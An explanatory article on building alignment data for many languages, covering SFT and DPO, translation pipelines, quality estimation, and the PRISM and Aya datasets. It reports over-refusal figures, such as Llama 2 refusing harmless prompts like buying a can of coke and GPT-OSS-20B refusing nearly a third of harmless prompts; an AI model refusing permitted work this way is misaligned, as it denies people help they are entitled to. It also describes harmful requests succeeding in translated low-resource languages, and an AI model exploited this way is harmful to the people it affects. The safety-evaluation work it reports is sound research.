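# Alignment data for many languages and cultures: translation, native writing and generation

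## What alignment data are and why most of them are in English

A large language model learns in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. It picks up grammar, facts and a range of styles this way, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then train it on alignment data, a far smaller set of examples that show how to answer, what to decline and which of two replies people prefer.

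Most alignment data are in English. A developer who wants a model to behave well in Hausa or Hindi can translate the English examples, ask speakers to write new ones, or have another model generate them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which method works best and who should decide what models learn from the examples.

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000. The data were over 96 percent English. The team acknowledged that this procedure aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

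### Example answers, preference pairs and refusals

The simplest kind of alignment data is a prompt paired with a good answer. For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg?" and the answer, written by a person, "About six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give each word of that answer a higher probability, given the prompt and the words before it. The model learns to imitate such answers, but plain SFT doesn't show it any answers to avoid.

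A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked. If a second answer to the egg question reads "Eggs are popular all over the world", a rater will mark the first as better. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods used the pairs to train a separate scoring model, then used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

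Let a be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer since the start, and b the same factor for the rejected one. In the simplest setting, DPO estimates the chance that a person would choose the preferred answer as a / (a + b), and training pushes this estimate toward 1. At the start, a and b both equal 1, so the estimate is one half. If the useful egg answer then becomes twice as probable and the empty one half as probable, the estimate rises to 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. The full formula raises both factors to the power β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more in each update.

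Refusals can be written in both formats. For SFT, a refusal is the example answer to a harmful prompt, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's flat. For DPO, it is the preferred response in a pair, and the other response complies with the request.

Too many refusals in the training data can teach a model to refuse prompts for the words they contain rather than for what they ask, so developers also need harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 of these by hand, including one about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and added unsafe prompts for contrast, such as ones about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38 percent of the harmless prompts outright and another 21.6 percent in part. It refused, for example, to say where to buy a can of coke. XSTest is a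 test, but such look-alikes now serve as training data too. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produce them in bulk by cutting the dangerous words out of a harmful prompt and filling the gaps with innocent ones.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in English, and it answers 4 of the harmful ones unsafely (2 percent) and refuses 5 of the harmless ones (5 percent). The tester then translates all 300 prompts into Zulu, and the model does worse on both measures, with 30 unsafe answers (15 percent) and 20 needless refusals (20 percent).

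Neither the attack success rate nor the refusal rate on harmless prompts means much alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests across 60 languages, for example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4 percent of the translated harmful prompts unsafely, but it refused 31.8 percent of the harmless ones.

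Both measures also depend on how prompts are labeled and answers are scored. The scorer is usually a model judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who spoke the languages to check the test prompts, the experts agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones, so some of what the benchmark counts as over-refusal may be reasonable caution. Detecting a refusal can also depend on the language. The original detector for OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 harmless prompts, works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) had to extend it with French and German keyword lists.

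### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled data, however many people speak it. The standard reference, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by their amount of unlabelled text, measured in Wikipedia pages, and their number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues. The table gives these classes. The number of languages in class 3 comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the scheme.

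| Class | Name | Unlabelled text | Labelled data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some | Almost none | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Some | A small set | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence | Insufficient | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
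| 4 | Underdogs | Large | Less than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Dominant | Dominant | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Most low-resource languages fall in classes 0 to 3, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). Those four classes include all but 25 of the languages and have about 3.4 billion speakers. Hebrew and Indonesian are among them because, although both had plenty of text online in 2020, they lacked labelled data. Alignment data are a kind of labelled data, so a language can have plenty of online text and still have almost no data for aligning a model.

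The scheme is becoming outdated. Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text a language has, and *Natural language processing for African languages* recommends counting the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) do roughly that in *BYOL*, counting words in a cleaned web corpus and grouping languages with thresholds of 5 million, 2 billion and 100 billion words. For languages below 5 million words, they consider it infeasible for now to build the language into a model directly, and recommend putting a translation system between the speaker and an English model. Their counts also show that the amount of text in a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Icelandic has a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, with millions of speakers, has very little.

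Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) give the broadest picture for 2026 in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them, and found no model for 2,171 languages. Inequality across languages was 0.910 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one language has everything. Most of the languages without a model are small, but some languages with many speakers also have few models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Igbo, with 31 million speakers, has only as many models as Breton, with some 200,000. These counts show where developers have put effort but do not measure the quality of the models, so the languages at the bottom may well be worse off than the counts suggest.

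### Why alignment data are scarcer than web text

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English's share at 42 percent of Common Crawl pages and 18 percent of the world's speakers. Pretraining data lean further toward English than the web does, according to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), which estimated the mix by letting models write at random and counting the languages they produced. Open alignment sets are even more heavily English. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that two well-known ones, Tulu and SmolTalk, are 95.4 and 99.3 percent English.

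Preference pairs have to be made deliberately, unlike web text, which is a by-product of people's lives online. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe HelpSteer3, an open set of some 40,000 human-judged pairs from the chip company NVIDIA. They required three to five independent annotators for every pair, and annotators of non-English pairs had to be fluent in the language. The non-English pairs make up a fifth of the set and cover 13 languages, of which Chinese has the most pairs and Indonesian the fewest. None of the 13 languages is in Joshi's classes 0 to 2. Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3 with eight earlier general-purpose sets, seven of which are in English only.

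The prompts are also biased, because they tend to come from people who already use chatbots. Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered, and roughly kept the original mix of languages. If chatbots work badly in a language, few people will use them in it, so the next round of training will have few prompts in that language.

Companies with popular products probably hold a lot of feedback in other languages, but they rarely publish it. This was one reason the French government opened compar:IA, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89 percent of the data in French. Few states have France's means, and for smaller languages even pairs of replies can be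 hard to gather. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, note this difficulty for Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore.

Harmful content is the most expensive part of alignment data to produce. Neuwinger and colleagues list four obstacles to collecting it. Recruiting native speakers for this sensitive work is slow and costly. Expert testers who write attacks by hand seldom cover small languages at scale. Machine translation keeps the English example but doesn't add the local extremist group or ethnic slur that would make it realistic. Finally, well-aligned models often refuse to translate or invent harmful prompts.

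This work can also be hard on the people who do it. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, most of whom label data and half of whom moderate content. Of these, 89 reported exposure to graphic material, 60 of them daily, and those with more exposure did not earn more. The most common pay was 200 to 300 dollars a month, against a national average of 540. The respondents volunteered through a workers' collective, so the figures may not hold for data workers in general.

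English-only data is a problem partly because good behaviour does not reliably carry over to other languages. InstructGPT gave some early hope that it would, since it sometimes followed instructions in other languages although its training data contained very few such instructions. Safety has carried over less reliably, and models often give harmful answers in low-resource languages to requests they refuse in English.

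### Language, country and culture

A language is a means of expression, a country is a legal and political unit, and a culture is a set of shared practices, references and norms. Discussions of "multilingual" data often treat the three as one thing, but their boundaries don't match well. India alone has about 456 living languages, as Occhini and colleagues note. English is an official language of Malawi, but fewer than 4 percent of Malawi's people speak it, according to Zamir and colleagues, and people use Chichewa and other local languages in daily life.

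English is the clearest case of one language shared by several cultures. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public alignment datasets for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as the -ize and -ise spellings. All 21 datasets favoured the American form, which made up 76 percent of the matches overall and 87 percent in the data on safety preferences. Schools, courts and newspapers in India and Nigeria inherited British conventions, so the datasets favour American forms over theirs too. These counts show that English data are not neutral between varieties of English, even before translation, but they cannot show that the data also carry American values.

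The same caution applies to data that speakers supply themselves. compar:IA requires no account and collects little information about its visitors, so a vote in French may come from Marseille, Dakar or Montréal. The vote is evidence about French-speaking users, but only weak evidence about France. Anyone filling the gap in alignment data has to say which of the three they are trying to serve, because a dataset in flawless Arabic can still suit users in Cairo much better than users in Casablanca.

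There are four positions on how to fill the gap in alignment data for languages other than English. The first is to translate the English data, which risks the stilted wording that researchers call translationese. The second is to let speakers write their own examples and combine these with translated and generated ones. The third is to have models generate the data, starting from local knowledge. The fourth is to leave the decision to countries or regions, which would build their own models.

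## The case for translating English alignment data

Translation lets developers reuse English alignment data, which are plentiful. The better datasets have already gone through several rounds of rating and filtering. Much of their content also applies across languages and cultures. A geometry proof is as valid in Thai as in English, and few societies would want a model to help someone poison a relative. If the translation is good, the developer benefits from the original checking without paying for it again.

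Translation also covers many languages at once. A developer who translates 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages has 3.3 million examples. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used machine translation to extend two sets of test prompts to 66 languages for a small open model. Adding a 67th language would take one more run of the same program. Because every version has the same content, the developer can compare a model's behaviour across languages prompt by prompt. A mistake in the English original ends up in every language, but correcting it once and rerunning the translation removes it from all of them.

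Developers already use large amounts of translated data for both safety and reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open model of that name, describes about 135,000 safety examples for SFT. About 45,000 are in English and 15,000 are in each language of translation, which implies six such languages. *ReasonXL*, a public collection of worked solutions to technical problems, has 2.5 million English examples and machine translations of all of them into German, French, Spanish and Italian, for a total of 12.7 million.

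### From Bactrian-X to current pipelines

The first large collections date from 2023. Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) built *Bactrian-X* from 67,000 English instructions, most of them generated by a model and the rest written by employees of the software company Databricks. They translated the instructions into 51 languages with Google Translate and had ChatGPT answer each one in the target language. With the English originals, this gave 3.4 million pairs of instructions and answers. They generated new answers because translating the English ones would have cost more and risked stilted wording.

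Okapi, another translated collection from 2023, added preference data. For each language, it offers 52,000 instructions with answers, 42,000 preference comparisons and 64,000 further instructions. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses Okapi to test whether a model can learn preferences in a new language from as few as 100 examples per training stage.

Bactrian-X used one translator for all languages and excluded any instruction that seemed to involve programming, because the translator might have garbled the code. Developers now tend to translate with language models, because they can tell a model what to leave unchanged, and they filter the output much more heavily.

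### A translation pipeline, step by step

Translating alignment data starts with cleaning the English source. For the Welsh chat data in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), developers removed 64,157 conversations in which the assistant talked about its own identity. A model trained on these could learn to introduce itself by another model's name. They also dropped 12,924 rows that were not in English, leaving about 260,000.

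No translation system is best in every language, so Salamanca and colleagues had two models translate the same sample into each language, scored both versions automatically, and used the scores to pick a model for that language.

The chosen model must translate the prompt rather than obey it. If a developer asks for a Hindi version of "Write a poem about the sea", the model may write the poem instead. Salamanca and colleagues therefore enclosed each prompt in tags that marked it as text to translate. The Jupiter-N developers also told their translation model to put its output in an unusual kind of bracket, so that a program could remove any remarks the model added.

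Code, formulas and web addresses have to stay as they are, because a Python program stops working if its commands are translated into Hindi. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, listed such items in the translation model's instructions and had it translate each prompt or answer as a whole, so that the sentences would fit together. Earlier systems often worked line by line. NVIDIA's developers dropped that method for Nemotron 3 Ultra after finding quality problems, and scores on a Japanese test of knowledge and reasoning rose significantly when they translated whole examples instead.

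Models can refuse to translate harmful examples, so Paul and colleagues used a safety classifier to find the unsafe items, about 5 percent of the total, and sent them to Google Translate, which typically does not refuse.

Developers can then translate the English answers too, or have models write new ones. Salamanca and colleagues translated the answers that were already good. For many of the other prompts, three teacher models (models whose answers become training data) each wrote an answer in the target language, and one of the three combined the best parts into one.

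Filtering is the last step, and it is sometimes crude. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes simple checks on a Spanish translation of a pretraining corpus. The program discarded a translated document if it seemed to be in the wrong language, was nearly empty, was less than a fifth the length of a longer source text, or was more than ten times as long as its source. Such rules catch refusals and runaway text, but not fluent mistranslations.

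To filter translations, developers need to judge their quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for pretraining data, one model translated each document, compared the result with the source and scored it from 0 to 100. The developers kept translations that scored at least 75, and acknowledged that a model may favour its own translations when it grades them.

### How quality estimation works without a reference

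The usual way to score a machine translation is to compare it with a human translation. Nobody has human translations of 3.3 million examples, so developers need a score that depends only on the source and the machine's output.

One early way to check translations was to translate them back into the original language. *Airavata* (2024), which introduced a Hindi model, translated each Hindi example back into English and kept the example only if the result shared enough words and strings of letters with the original. This is a weak test of style, because a clumsy word-for-word Hindi sentence may come back as perfect English.

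Quality estimation learns from past human ratings instead. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), these come from annual translation contests, where people scored each translation from 0 to 100. A widely used system is CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, built for one such contest. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) sets out how it works:

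1. A multilingual language model converts the source sentence and its translation into two lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. A small network combines the two lists into a single predicted score.
3. Training adjusts the system to reduce the squared gap between its prediction and the human rating. If raters gave a translation 80 and the system predicts 70, the penalty is 10², or 100; a prediction of 78 brings it down to 4.
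4. Optionally, training also uses two translations of one sentence, and pushes the score of the better one above the other by at least a set margin.

Once trained, the system can score a pair that no human has seen. Salamanca and colleagues chose their translators using a model related to CometKiwi and a version made for African languages.

These scores have known weaknesses. When *Tiny Aya*'s developers checked their translated test questions, coding questions consistently scored much lower than others, and scores were unreliable for prompts too long for the scoring system to read in full. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compared five kinds of translation. Unlike the human raters, CometKiwi ranked Google Translate first and the official human translation last. The official version may have scored lower because it included a few explanations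 for foreign readers that were not in the source. Such scores are therefore safer for discarding bad translations than for choosing between good ones.

### What filtering achieved in Hindi

Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how much filtering matters. They started with a Hindi-adapted model and 200,000 English examples, then added Hindi translations from either Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, or Google Translate. A model judge rated each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on all five. They then filtered again for whether the translated answer still suited the translated question, and about half of the data failed.

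The table gives scores on four Hindi tests after SFT.

| Hindi data added | Translator | Open questions (1–5) | School maths (%) | Following instructions (%) | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.71 | 30.10 | 44.17 | 3.44 |
| 40,000 filtered | Llama | 4.29 | 40.79 | 45.92 | 4.67 |
| 200,000 unfiltered | Llama | 4.18 | 43.44 | 43.77 | 4.43 |
| 40,000 filtered | Google | 4.24 | 37.45 | 44.65 | 4.37 |
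| 200,000 unfiltered | Google | 4.05 | 44.50 | 46.63 | 4.55 |

With Llama's translations, 40,000 filtered examples beat 200,000 unfiltered ones on every test except mathematics. With Google's, the smaller set did better only on the open questions. Lemofouet and colleagues' review of safety alignment in low-resource languages says that 40,000 filtered samples match or exceed 200,000 unfiltered ones, which is only partly right. None of the four tests measures safety. The advantage also faded when the researchers added DPO, after which models trained on filtered data scored about the same as models trained on roughly twice as much unfiltered data. Filtering saved computing time but did not clearly produce a better model.

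The gain from adding any Hindi was larger. Even 40,000 translated examples raised the mathematics score by 7 to 11 points, although the test was a corrected translation from English, which may suit a model trained on translations. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping NVIDIA team, found that translated Hindi data brought an improvement in DPO but not in SFT. The two teams filtered their data differently, and their methods differed in other ways too, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

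### How much carries over between languages

Paul and colleagues also trained models on the Hindi examples alone. With 40,000 of them and no English, the mathematics score was 34.72 percent, against 40.79 percent when the English data were included. This improvement in Hindi from English examples is cross-lingual transfer, the other main argument for building on English data. A multilingual model has already learned a good deal of Hindi in pretraining. It still lacks the habit of answering a question or working through a problem in steps, and it can learn much of that in any language.

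*Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known early evidence. The team translated 4,640 English instructions and their answers into 11 languages and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on various mixtures of the examples. Replacing about 40 English examples with translated ones, fewer than four per language, substantially improved how well the model followed instructions in those languages. In a similar experiment, adding only five languages also improved results in six that were missing from the fine-tuning data. A larger version of PaLM 2 judged the answers and agreed with human raters 75 to 79.5 percent of the time in the four languages the team checked.

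PaLM 2 was pretrained on hundreds of languages, and the test covered only general instructions. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) tested more tasks and larger amounts of data. The team kept 10,000 English examples fixed and added as many as 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. For a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), results on summarization and general instructions stopped improving after about 400 examples per language. Mathematics needed about 13 times as many. A model five times larger did almost as well with English data alone. The gap between languages in the training mix and languages outside it stayed about as wide however much data the team added. A "pinch" was enough for simple tasks and large models, but not for a small model learning mathematics.

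In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out 220 training runs on translated data, using models of up to 8 billion parameters and two tasks, school mathematics and writing commands that call other software. Adding one other language to the English data raised accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in software commands. Accuracy in languages not included in the training sets rose by 1.6 and 3.4 points. English accuracy also improved in three quarters of the comparisons. The bilingual sets were twice as large as the English-only ones, with the same problems in both languages, so part of the gain may come from the extra text.

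Low-resource languages that differ greatly from the others in the mix benefited least from transfer, and Dhaliwal and colleagues advise collecting at least some data in them directly. In general, they consider translating existing English data sufficient and call it a "low-overhead intervention". They did not test refusals, so their results don't show whether safety training transfers as well as arithmetic.

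A developer can also serve many languages with one model. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that one model trained on several languages did as well as or better than a separate model for each, given the same total computing budget. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Bactrian-X, whose single-language models beat the multilingual one by 1 to 4 points on average. Very small models may lack the capacity for many languages. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' tests, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got slightly worse at software commands once the mix grew beyond four or five languages.

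### Cost against quality

Fluent speakers often write better examples than a machine can translate, as critics of translation point out, but translation is much cheaper. Li and colleagues paid about $10,000 for translation and $3,000 for ChatGPT's answers, or less than half a cent per pair. If a speaker needed ten minutes to write and check each example, the 3.4 million non-English pairs would take about 570,000 hours, or a year's work for about 285 people.

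Native speakers rated more than 80 percent of the Bactrian-X answers satisfactory in Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, but gave low marks to many of the Tamil and Burmese ones. Machine translation has improved since then. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that Cohere's translation model handled more than 90 percent of its training documents without a major error, even at an early stage of training. If one example in ten still had such an error, a set of 3.3 million would contain 330,000 bad ones, so filtering remains necessary. It is also affordable, because a developer who discards half of the translations, as Paul and colleagues did, can make up the loss by translating twice as much English.

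But transfer weakens the cost argument for some kinds of data. If a few hundred examples per language are enough for general instructions, speakers can write them. At ten minutes each, 400 examples take about 67 hours. Shimabucoro and colleagues' smaller model needed about 5,000 examples for mathematics, which would take more than 800 hours per language to write, and the writers would have to be good at mathematics. Translation saves the most on tasks like these, which need many examples and have the same right answer everywhere.

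## The case for combining speakers' writing, translation and generation: the Aya project

Translated data contain only what someone first wrote in English. An English dataset is unlikely to include questions about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam harvest, or how many nests there are in the old pigeon tower at Meybod in Iran. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) includes both questions, with answers, collected from speakers of Igbo and Persian.

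Languages also differ in how they express politeness. Japanese, Javanese, Persian, Yoruba and many others have different forms for formal and informal settings, or for people of different age and standing. In Yoruba, the pronoun that roughly means "they" can refer to a group or, respectfully, to one person. A translator can't tell from the English word "you" which level of politeness to use, but a fluent speaker usually knows.

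Speakers also know what is dangerous or insulting where they live. The Aya project collected some of this knowledge in a separate red-teaming study, in which speakers wrote harmful prompts and marked each harm as global or local.

No group of speakers can write millions of examples in dozens of languages, so the Aya project, which Cohere's research lab ran with volunteers around the world, combined three sources. Speakers wrote and corrected examples, most of the examples came from translation, and models generated answers. The project's later models depend more and more on translation and generated answers.

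### Asking people in many countries what they prefer

Speakers can contribute judgements as well as text. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from a model. Most then held two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject on which people in their community disagree.

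Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the rater's anonymized profile.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, one Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral gained seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings of the top ten.

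Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population looked at least as good as when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the first choice of more than 45 percent of the American sample. A developer who collects preferences from one group and reports only the average could easily miss both facts.

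PRISM was cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages came to about £15,750, or 23 pence per rated answer. This excludes the recruitment platform's fee, the cost of running the models and the researchers' time.

PRISM was cheap partly because it recruited people who were easy to reach. All the participants spoke English and had signed up with Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. At least 300 came from Britain and 300 from the United States, because Kirk and colleagues wanted a sample from each country that matched its census. The group as a whole skewed white, Western and educated. A Kenyan participant in PRISM does paid online tasks in English, and may want different things from a model than a Kenyan who would only write to it in Swahili.

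Kirk and colleagues also defend participation on grounds of justice, since people have an interest in shaping technology that affects them. They concede that PRISM offers only a limited form of participation, because the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits and developers are free to ignore their feedback.

### How volunteers built the Aya Dataset

The Aya project covered more languages than PRISM and did not pay its contributors. Anyone fluent in a language could register on its website, and 2,997 people in 119 countries did. Volunteers known as language ambassadors promoted the work in their communities, and organizers held monthly open meetings. A leaderboard ranked contributors by day, week and language.

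Practical details affected who could take part. The website at first required an account with Discord, a chat service that is hard to access or little used in some countries, so the organizers also allowed Google accounts. Nearly half the users worked on phones.

Volunteers had three tasks:

1. They could write a new prompt and answer, which earned two points.
2. They could edit an existing pair, which earned up to three. The pair might come from another volunteer, an older dataset or a machine translation.
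3. They could rate other people's edits with a thumbs up or down.

New examples went into the queue for editing, and edited ones went into the queue for rating. Halfway through, the organizers introduced a quality score for each volunteer, based on ratings from other speakers of the language. An edit entered the final dataset only if it changed at least five characters. A language needed at least 50 contributions to be included.

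The result was 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Of these, 138,844 were new, 43,641 were edited versions of volunteers' own examples, and 21,629 were edits of existing data. Since the dataset keeps both an original and its edited version, the number of distinct examples is probably closer to 160,000.

Other speakers approved of about 81 percent of the volunteers' original examples, compared with about 50 percent for xP3, an older collection built from existing datasets. But the approval rate isn't an independent measure. The reviewers were also volunteers and tended to prefer longer examples, and the organizers had told them to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

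Peer review also missed some poor examples. One person contributed 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic in which the prompt was the start of a passage and the answer was the rest. Such examples teach a model little about answering questions.

Very few volunteers corrected machine translations. The organizers had loaded about a million translated pairs into the website, but only 7,757 corrected ones reached the dataset. Some of the others may have needed no correction, but volunteers probably never read most of them.

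Finding willing and able writers in 65 languages was perhaps a bigger obstacle to collecting more examples than money was. At PRISM's wage and ten minutes per example, the whole Aya Dataset would have cost about £306,000, a small sum for a company that trains language models.

### Who the volunteers were

The number of contributions per language did not follow the usual ranking of languages by resources. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, had the most, with 14,597 examples, while English made up 2 percent of the dataset. Asia supplied 58.8 percent of contributions and Africa 27.4 percent. Thirty-one of the 65 languages are in Joshi's classes 0 to 2, the least-resourced.

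These totals often came from only a few people. The median language had 15 contributors, and 12 languages had five or fewer. One person wrote or edited all the Zulu examples, and another all the Sindhi ones, although both languages have millions of speakers. For those two languages, the dataset reflects one person's vocabulary, interests and sense of what is polite.

The volunteers were also younger and more often male than the populations they came from. More than two thirds were between 18 and 35, and 68 percent were men. They needed free time, an internet connection and some interest in AI. Singh and colleagues note that the French examples might cover the history and food of France in detail but include little about French speakers in Québec, Togo or Senegal. The Malay data include no contributions in the regional dialects widely spoken in some Malaysian states.

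War also affected the data. Burmese had 35 motivated volunteers at first, but they withdrew as the civil war in Myanmar spread, and the ambassador for Armenian left because of the conflict there.

A survey researcher can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. PRISM allows some of this because each rating comes with a profile. Aya's Sindhi data has no other contributors to give weight to, so Aya's examples are better treated as good writing by particular people than as evidence of what a population wants. But they can supply local content that no translation would contain. The Telugu ambassador made sure to include as many poems as possible in the Sathakam form, which Telugu children learn at school and chatbots barely cover.

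### From 204,000 examples to 513 million

The Aya Collection, released alongside the Aya Dataset, has 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 for every one that a volunteer wrote or edited. Most of the rest came from templates and machine translation.

A template turns an existing dataset into prompts and answers. For example, if a researcher has 10,000 Swahili news articles labelled by topic, a speaker can write one Swahili sentence, such as "Which topic does this article belong to?", and a program can attach it to every article and use the label as the answer. This produces 10,000 examples from a few minutes of the speaker's work. Earlier collections had mostly used English instructions, or machine translations of them, even when the texts were in other languages. Aya's volunteers wrote templates in their own languages, and the project applied these and others to 44 datasets.

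Templated examples are repetitive, and their answers are often only a word or two long. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a larger version of xP3, the older collection. At least two reviewers read every template, and they removed half of the English ones and 36 percent of the others. The removed templates had errors, led to very short answers, or differed only slightly from another template. This used people's time efficiently, since rejecting one bad template can remove thousands of bad examples.

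For the translated part, the project used NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, to translate 19 English datasets into 101 languages. Translation quality, measured from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human translation, ranged from 10.9 in NLLB's worst language to 69.6 in its best. Singh and colleagues discarded the output for Arabic written in Latin script and for Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, written in Arabic script.

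The project also needed speakers for testing. One English test question reads "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small river fish, but NLLB translated the two options into Spanish as the words for "discouraged" and "tired". Singh and colleagues hired professional editors to correct 200 translated test prompts in six languages. They also set aside 250 volunteer-written examples in each of seven languages as a test without translated text.

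### How much the human writing mattered in Aya 101

Aya 101, released in February 2024, was the first model trained on these data. Üstün and colleagues started from mT5, an old model from Google, because no better open model had been pretrained on as many as 101 languages. They had 203 million examples available but limited training to 25 million. The volunteers' examples would have made up less than 1 percent of the 25 million.

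To find out how much weight to give each source, they trained three versions of the model on different mixtures. The table gives the share of each source and the results on four kinds of test, where higher is better. The translated share includes 6.8 million examples made from English chatbot prompts, which Cohere's model answered in English before NLLB translated them.

| Mixture | Volunteers' data | Templated and other existing data | Translated data | Reasoning and language tasks | Translation into English | Summaries | Question answering |
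|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human writing | 25% | 30% | 45% | 73.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 77.9 |
| More templates | 20% | 50% | 30% | 75.1 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 78.8 |
| More translation | 10% | 20% | 70% | 73.9 | 29.1 | 22.0 | 77.8 |

The mixture with the most human writing did not come first on any of the four. Üstün and colleagues chose the translation-heavy version as the final model.

The experiment is weaker evidence about human writing than the table suggests. There were only about 200,000 volunteer examples, so making them a quarter of the training data meant showing the model each one about 31 times. Six million different examples by speakers might have had a different effect. The tests also had short or checkable answers, as do many tasks in the templated data. None of them measured a model's ability to write, for example, a respectful letter in Yoruba.

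Professional raters in seven languages compared Aya 101 with two models made by training the same mT5 base on templated data. They preferred Aya 101 in about 77 percent of comparisons, mainly because it answered more fully and made more sense. They also reported repetition, odd word choices and grammar mistakes in its answers, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated training data caused many of these faults.

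### Choosing the best teacher for each prompt

One way to avoid such errors is to have a model write its answers directly in the target language. A developer then has to choose a teacher model, and no model is best in every language. In *Multilingual Arbitrage*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing the teacher.

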